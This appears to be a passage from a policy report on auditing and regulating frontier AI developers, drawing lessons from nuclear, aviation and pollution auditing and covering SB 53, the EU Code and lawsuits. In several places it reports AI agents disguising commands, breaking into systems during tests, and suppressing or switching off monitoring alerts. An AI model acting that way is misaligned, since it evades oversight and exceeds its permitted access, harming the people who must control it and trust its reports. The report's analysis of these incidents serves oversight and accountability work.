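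INPO also has the NRC's regulatory power behind it. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Claims Journal (2010) reported that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation.

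The evidence that INPO made plants safer is encouraging but weaker than its reputation suggests. Camacho notes that the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO began, but serious accidents are rare anyway, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Camacho also describes a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These are useful signs of a well-run plant, and they also save money, since INPO says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. But because every operator joined, researchers can't compare members with similar non-members, which King and Lenox were able to do for chemicals.

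INPO's success may also be reducing government oversight. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, which Nieh has justified partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Toffel and Short similarly found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that policed themselves. If INPO works partly because of the threat of the NRC, a weaker NRC could make INPO less effective.

New companies are also less keen to join. Only one of nine companies in a government pilot scheme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, one of the others, said it was too early to commit fully because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors.

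### How Boeing helped certify its own aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software that could push the nose down was central to both crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe, but Boeing employees had done some of the certification work.

The FAA authorises certain employees of a manufacturer to check parts of a design on its behalf. Congress had required this kind of delegation, as Good Morning America explains. Delegating is sensible in that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA would need far more staff to do everything itself. But Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers, and it was under pressure to get the aircraft into service.

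The House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)). It found several cases in which Boeing's authorised employees didn't pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. According to Business Jet Traveler, one raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but never told the FAA, and the design didn't change enough.

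The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). So the agency sometimes made the decision Boeing wanted even when it had the right expertise.

The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said of the aircraft that "it was compliant and not safe". An AI company could also be compliant and unsafe if it followed every clause of a safety framework that didn't cover the danger. Better auditing of compliance wouldn't help unless the auditors could also report that the rules were inadequate.

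The Boeing case is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and it examines one disaster rather than a sample of delegated certifications, many of which presumably went well. It can't establish that FAA staff would have prevented the crashes if they had done all the certification work. But it shows in detail how a warning can fail to reach the people who could act on it, even when the law requires government approval.

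### How well the conditions carry over to AI

| What seems to have helped | Where | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector's income doesn't depend on a favourable report | Gujarat trial | Each signatory of the Accord hires its own auditor |
| Someone rechecks the inspector's work | Gujarat trial | The Accord doesn't provide for it |
| Inspectors measure the harm directly | Gujarat trial | Possible for some safeguards, but not for the risk of a catastrophe |
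| A regulator acts on bad results | Gujarat and nuclear power | Government testers can't block a release, though other agencies have sometimes intervened |
| Companies suffer from each other's failures | Nuclear power | Partly, through public opinion and the threat of new laws |
| Companies have little to lose by helping each other | Nuclear power | No, because they compete for the same customers and staff |

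The small number of frontier developers should make cooperation easier. King and Lenox discuss an old idea in economics that large groups need penalties to stop members leaving the work to others, while in a small group one or two members may care enough to do most of the work themselves. The Accord has six signatories, while Responsible Care had about 160 firms in 1996. But a small number helps less if important developers stay outside, as the new reactor companies are doing with INPO. The Accord doesn't include the Chinese developers, for example.

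Competition is a bigger obstacle. Rees found that government regulation had limited competition between nuclear operators, so a plant could explain a better procedure to another without losing customers. If OpenAI's engineers inspected Anthropic, they would see research plans worth billions of dollars. Peer inspection at AI companies would probably need independent staff, who would share with rivals only the lessons that don't reveal how a model works. Companies could start by sharing lessons about flaws in test environments, since the Hugging Face attack and the failures at other testers had similar causes.

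AI companies also share less of the damage when something goes wrong at one of them. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for every company, but a smaller failure might only send that company's customers to its rivals, so the rivals have less reason to help prevent it.

Immature AI standards are a problem for any auditor. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later and expect a similar number. Some AI safeguards can be checked in a similar way. Suppose an auditor reports that 3 out of 100 attacks got past a company's filters. A second team then repeats 20 of the 100 attacks on the same version of the model, and six get through, when at most three should. Models don't respond identically every time, so a difference of one would mean little, but a difference this large would be a good reason to investigate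 the auditor.

A second team can't recheck a judgment that the chance of losing control of a model is "very low" the way it can recheck a measurement. Two honest and competent auditors might disagree, and both might be wrong. Auditors can still check whether the company did the tests it describes, left out unwelcome results, or ignored objections from its staff. Their reports should make clear which conclusions rest on measurements and which on judgment, because otherwise readers may trust both equally.

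### Designing an audit for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed proposals so far for auditing AI companies. It recommends that auditors examine whole companies, including models that only staff use, information security and how managers make safety decisions. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack left out OpenAI's internal response, which such an audit would cover. Several contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they know the practical difficulties, but some of their employers could gain from a larger market for audits.

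The four proposed AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company. At the fourth level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Suppose a company claims that its filters cover every customer. An auditor at a low level might test the filters on the public model and accept the company's word that all customers get the same version. At a higher level, the auditor would inspect each customer's settings and interview the engineers who can change them. At the highest level, the auditor would also need to establish that nobody had altered the records before the visit.

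Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they regard as the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, so for now even a good audit can't rule out that a company is deliberately misleading its auditor.

Depending on the assurance level, auditors would interview staff and see model internals, training processes, records of decisions, and how the company divides its computing power. With this access to OpenAI in 2023, outsiders could have checked whether its Superalignment team was getting the computing power it was promised. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its premises. But even a high assurance level shouldn't reassure anyone if the auditor has a reason to please the company. Gujarat's auditors could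 measure everything they needed to and still reported false numbers.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial ties and to use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It would also impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and AI companies. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat's existing limits on repeat business and penalties for false reports didn't prevent widespread false reporting. The proposal also includes a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The Gujarat results suggest that this body should repeat some of the auditors' tests without warning instead of only reviewing their paperwork.

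Brundage and colleagues want people to "urgently" explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. The evidence from Gujarat arguably supports going further and making a central fund the default. Each developer would pay into the fund, which would choose the auditor and set the fee. Auditors depend more on each client when the market is small. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms submitted 340 reports, or about eight each, so a firm could tolerate losing one angry client. If three auditors shared six AI developers equally, each client would provide half of an auditor's income.

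Random assignment would also need some changes to work for AI. An AI auditor may take months to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex cases. A fund could exclude auditors with a conflict of interest, assign one of the rest at random for three years, and then rotate to another. The company should be able to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues propose, but not to dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome conclusion.

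Some evaluators take no money from the companies they evaluate. METR, for example, took none when it investigated OpenAI's agents. This removes one reason to be lenient, but the evaluator still needs the company to invite it back. A central fund would help with both problems if companies that joined also had to accept whichever auditor the fund sent.

Under the proposal, the public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full version. INPO's experience suggests that confidential findings can work, but its members know that insurers will respond to poor performance and that the NRC can shut a plant down. AI companies lack most of these outside pressures, so public reporting matters more for them. At a minimum, the summary should give the assurance level, what the auditor asked to see but was refused, and any serious problem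 the company hasn't fixed. The full report should also go directly to someone outside the company with the power to act, so that a warning doesn't reach only a manager, as happened at Boeing.

Audit findings can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, an audit of a model's filters in March would no longer count if the company replaced the filters in April. Brundage and colleagues also propose continuous automated monitoring, which would make it harder for a company to behave well only during an auditor's visit. Factories in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls only on those days.

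There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat trial by assigning some of them to honest auditors and comparing the results. But a central fund could randomly choose which of the auditors' findings a second team rechecks. If the fund published how often the two teams disagreed, outsiders would learn within a few years how accurate the audits were, though not whether they had made the companies safer.

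## What changed when promises gained legal force

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking the developer's own safety framework. In August, the European Union gained the power to enforce its rules on frontier models, and a New York law takes effect in January 2027. The companies still write their own frameworks, but the largest developers must now have one.

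### How SB 53 works

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, better known as SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It deals with catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must:

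1. publish a framework describing, among other things, its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it manages risks from models that only its staff use;
2. follow that framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
3. publish a report by the day it releases a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outsiders played;
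4. regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risks from internal use;
5. report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
6. give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and not retaliate against them for telling their managers, the attorney general or a federal authority.

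Only the attorney general can sue over a breach. The penalty depends on how serious the breach is, up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety. For example, a company must describe its approach to outside assessment but doesn't have to hire an assessor. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits and allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with a computing cost of $500 million, the maximum would have been $50 million. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 53 also became milder before it passed. An analysis for the California Legislature lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and a narrower definition of some incidents, which count only if they result in harm.

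Because of that narrower definition, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found agents disguising their commands during a test of hacking, not of deception, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this provision applied.

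The protection for staff has a similar gap. The law doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, and Tomek Korbak said OpenAI gave his contact with METR as the reason for dismissing him. Staff who report to the attorney general get much stronger protection than a company's promise provides. If a safety employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

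### When a vague promise is safer for the company

Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late, which broke its voluntary policy but had no legal consequences. If a company put the same deadline in its SB 53 framework, a three-day delay could violate the law. The law excuses false statements a company made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

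| Wording in the framework | What the company does | Could the attorney general show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| "We will repeat the tests every three months" | Finishes three days late | Yes, though probably a minor one |
| "We will repeat the tests as appropriate" | Waits a year | With difficulty, because the company can argue that a year was appropriate |
| "We may repeat the tests" | Never repeats them | Probably not |

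So the company with the best testing record of the three faces the most legal risk. A cautious lawyer would advise it to change "every three months" to "as appropriate", which would remove the only promise outsiders could check.

The law also penalises a company for failing to publish a compliant framework, and the attorney general could argue that a document full of statements about what the company "may" do doesn't comply, because it doesn't describe the company's approach to anything. But the attorney general could more easily enforce minimum requirements written into the law, such as how often a company must repeat a test or when it must bring in an outside assessor.

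### The European Code and New York's law

The EU gives companies less room to be vague. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly the severe risks that frontier frameworks cover. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

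Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and has to show its compliance in some other way. Smaller developers can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly on the safety and security chapter and which anyone may copy.

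Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

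### The second document

OpenAI and Anthropic each responded to the new laws by writing a separate legal document and keeping their older safety policies voluntary.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal document | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) |
| Risks it covers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control |
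| Voluntary document | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Main promises in the voluntary document | Safeguards at the High and Critical levels, including during development at Critical | Conditions for delaying a model, Risk Reports, the Roadmap |

The frameworks that companies wrote to comply with the law cover some risks that they removed from their voluntary policies. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the governance framework it wrote for California and the EU includes harmful manipulation. Anthropic's compliance framework covered cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons two months before the company removed them from its voluntary policy. This is some of the clearest evidence that the laws changed what companies promise.

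The change may have little effect in practice. OpenAI defines three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, for which it calls its approach "exploratory". It also doesn't commit to consulting outside experts, saying only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from them. The document applies to models that OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, so it might not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

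The companies' most demanding promises are mostly in their voluntary documents. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework, it described the Preparedness Framework as the place where it sets out practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says its Responsible Scaling Policy reflects what the company thinks best practice should be, even where this differs from the law.

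Companies keep the documents separate for a good reason. If every sentence of a safety policy could lead to a fine, they would probably delete their ambitious goals. But the separation also means that the law doesn't protect those goals. In December, Anthropic fairly described SB 53 as a law that would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition grew. Anthropic's promise to pause, however, was in the voluntary policy, and the company dropped it eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Even if the promise had been in the legal document, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change and a justification.

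### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has several times accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber abilities, and Midas argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported.

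This dispute shows how much a company can benefit from an unclear sentence. The dispute may also be harder to repeat. OpenAI now names the governance framework as its legal document for California, so the law apparently no longer covers the document containing the disputed sentence.

In September Midas alleged that OpenAI had breached the newer document, its governance framework, at least three times. The framework describes risk tiers, but OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. It instead rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

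Anyone can see that the tiers are missing without access to OpenAI's records, but it's less clear that this breaks the law. The governance framework commits OpenAI to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", so the accusation is weak for manipulation, which has no defined tiers.

The accusation looks stronger for loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk, and SB 53 requires a public summary of the results of such assessments by the day of release. OpenAI could reply that the alignment tests in its system cards are that summary. A court would then have to decide whether a reader can infer from those tests how likely OpenAI thinks loss of control is.

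Midas can't bring that case itself. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). No court had ruled on any of the alleged breaches of SB 53 by early December.

### The Commission's inquiries

Before the Commission used its new powers, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins by their agents. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This allows a direct comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure on the same subject within a few months, because the regulator could insist on more than the companies had volunteered.

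Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company by 6 December. It said it was still assessing their replies, though Bloomberg had reported that proceedings could begin in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

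Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests. The act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption protects both companies because the break-ins happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

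The exemption may fit OpenAI's unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the attacking agents ran on. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public two days before the attack began. A model that customers already use is harder to describe as pure research, even if this particular use was a test.

A broad exemption would let a company run its most dangerous experiments outside the law until release. A narrow one could leave companies open to penalties for running tests that regulators want, and some might respond by testing less. The Commission could reduce the second problem by judging how well a company contained a test and responded to warnings, instead of penalising it whenever a model behaves badly.

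### Lawsuits under older laws

Governments can also use laws that have nothing to do with AI. These suits contain allegations that no court has yet upheld.

| Plaintiff | Defendants | Main allegation | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (June 2026) | OpenAI and Sam Altman | They hid the dangers of ChatGPT, including from parents and children | Penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrender of profits, and court orders to change the company's conduct |
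| Nonprofits including Public Citizen (November 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | Developing the most advanced models is an unfair business practice | A halt to further development of those models |
| California (November 2026) | OpenAI | It tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public | Court-ordered changes and surrender of profits |

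The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. The state seeks penalties and court orders on ten claims, including fraud and negligence (PPC Land, 2026). In the complaint, the Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges the rest "upon information and belief", which means that the state believes it but doesn't claim to know it first-hand.

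The nonprofits' suit seeks the most, asking a court to stop a whole line of research. It cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reported in November 2026. Those warnings are evidence that the leaders took the danger seriously, but a judge would still need to find that state business law allows a court to do this.

California's suit follows directly from the Hugging Face attack. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports the coalition's view that the company may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Bonta opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena in late September, according to California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation,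 Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers the public at large. This claim doesn't depend on OpenAI having broken a written promise, so vague wording in its promises is less of a defence. He also alleges that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If a court agrees, even a voluntary promise could have legal consequences. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published.

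Bonta's complaint cites as evidence OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents the company used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Other companies may conclude that it's safer to publish less. Legal duties to report incidents can limit this effect, because staying silent then carries a legal risk too.

A subpoena doesn't guarantee quick answers, either. Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). METR got extensive records without legal powers because OpenAI invited it to investigate. But its investigation didn't cover the company's own decisions, whereas a court could order OpenAI to hand over records of why staff let the test continue in June.

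### Federal proposals and the risk of freezing bad standards

Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December. Senator Mark Warner has proposed giving the government 45 days of access to models, up from a maximum of 30 under the June 2026 executive order. The extra 15 days would help testers, but whether a company can refuse access matters more, and under the order it can.

A federal law could also weaken the rules, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In a policy proposal, Anthropic argues that Congress should override state laws only if it passes measures at least as strong as the proposal's, and only on specific subjects such as tests for catastrophic risks.

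Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. It preferred a federal law but thought AI was advancing too fast to wait for one (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI lobbied against the bill, then called for a stronger version in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. The rules could still be good even if that is true. Legislators can reduce this effect on competitors by keeping the revenue threshold, which exempts most start-ups.

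A more fundamental objection is that legislation could freeze standards that aren't ready. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a version of this argument about OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. The blueprint's main requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on test methods, measurements and certified assessors that don't yet exist. The institute says the obligations form a sequence in which some steps must wait for others.

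Anthropic's early policy shows the danger of writing a company's voluntary rules into law. The company dropped its three-month testing rule and sixfold safety margin after about a year. If California had copied them into a statute, every large developer might still be following them.

Supporters of legislation can reply that a law doesn't need to specify test methods. SB 53 leaves them to the companies and makes each company review its framework every year. From January 2027, a state department must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, could become outdated if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

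SB 53's flexibility is a problem because it also allows vague wording such as "as appropriate". The objection that standards are immature is convincing for details such as the pass mark in a biological weapons test, which a regulator could set in guidance and revise as the science improves. It is much less convincing for duties that need no new science. A legislature could already require companies to publish test results by the day of release, let an outside auditor see the records, and give 90 days' notice before weakening a safety rule.
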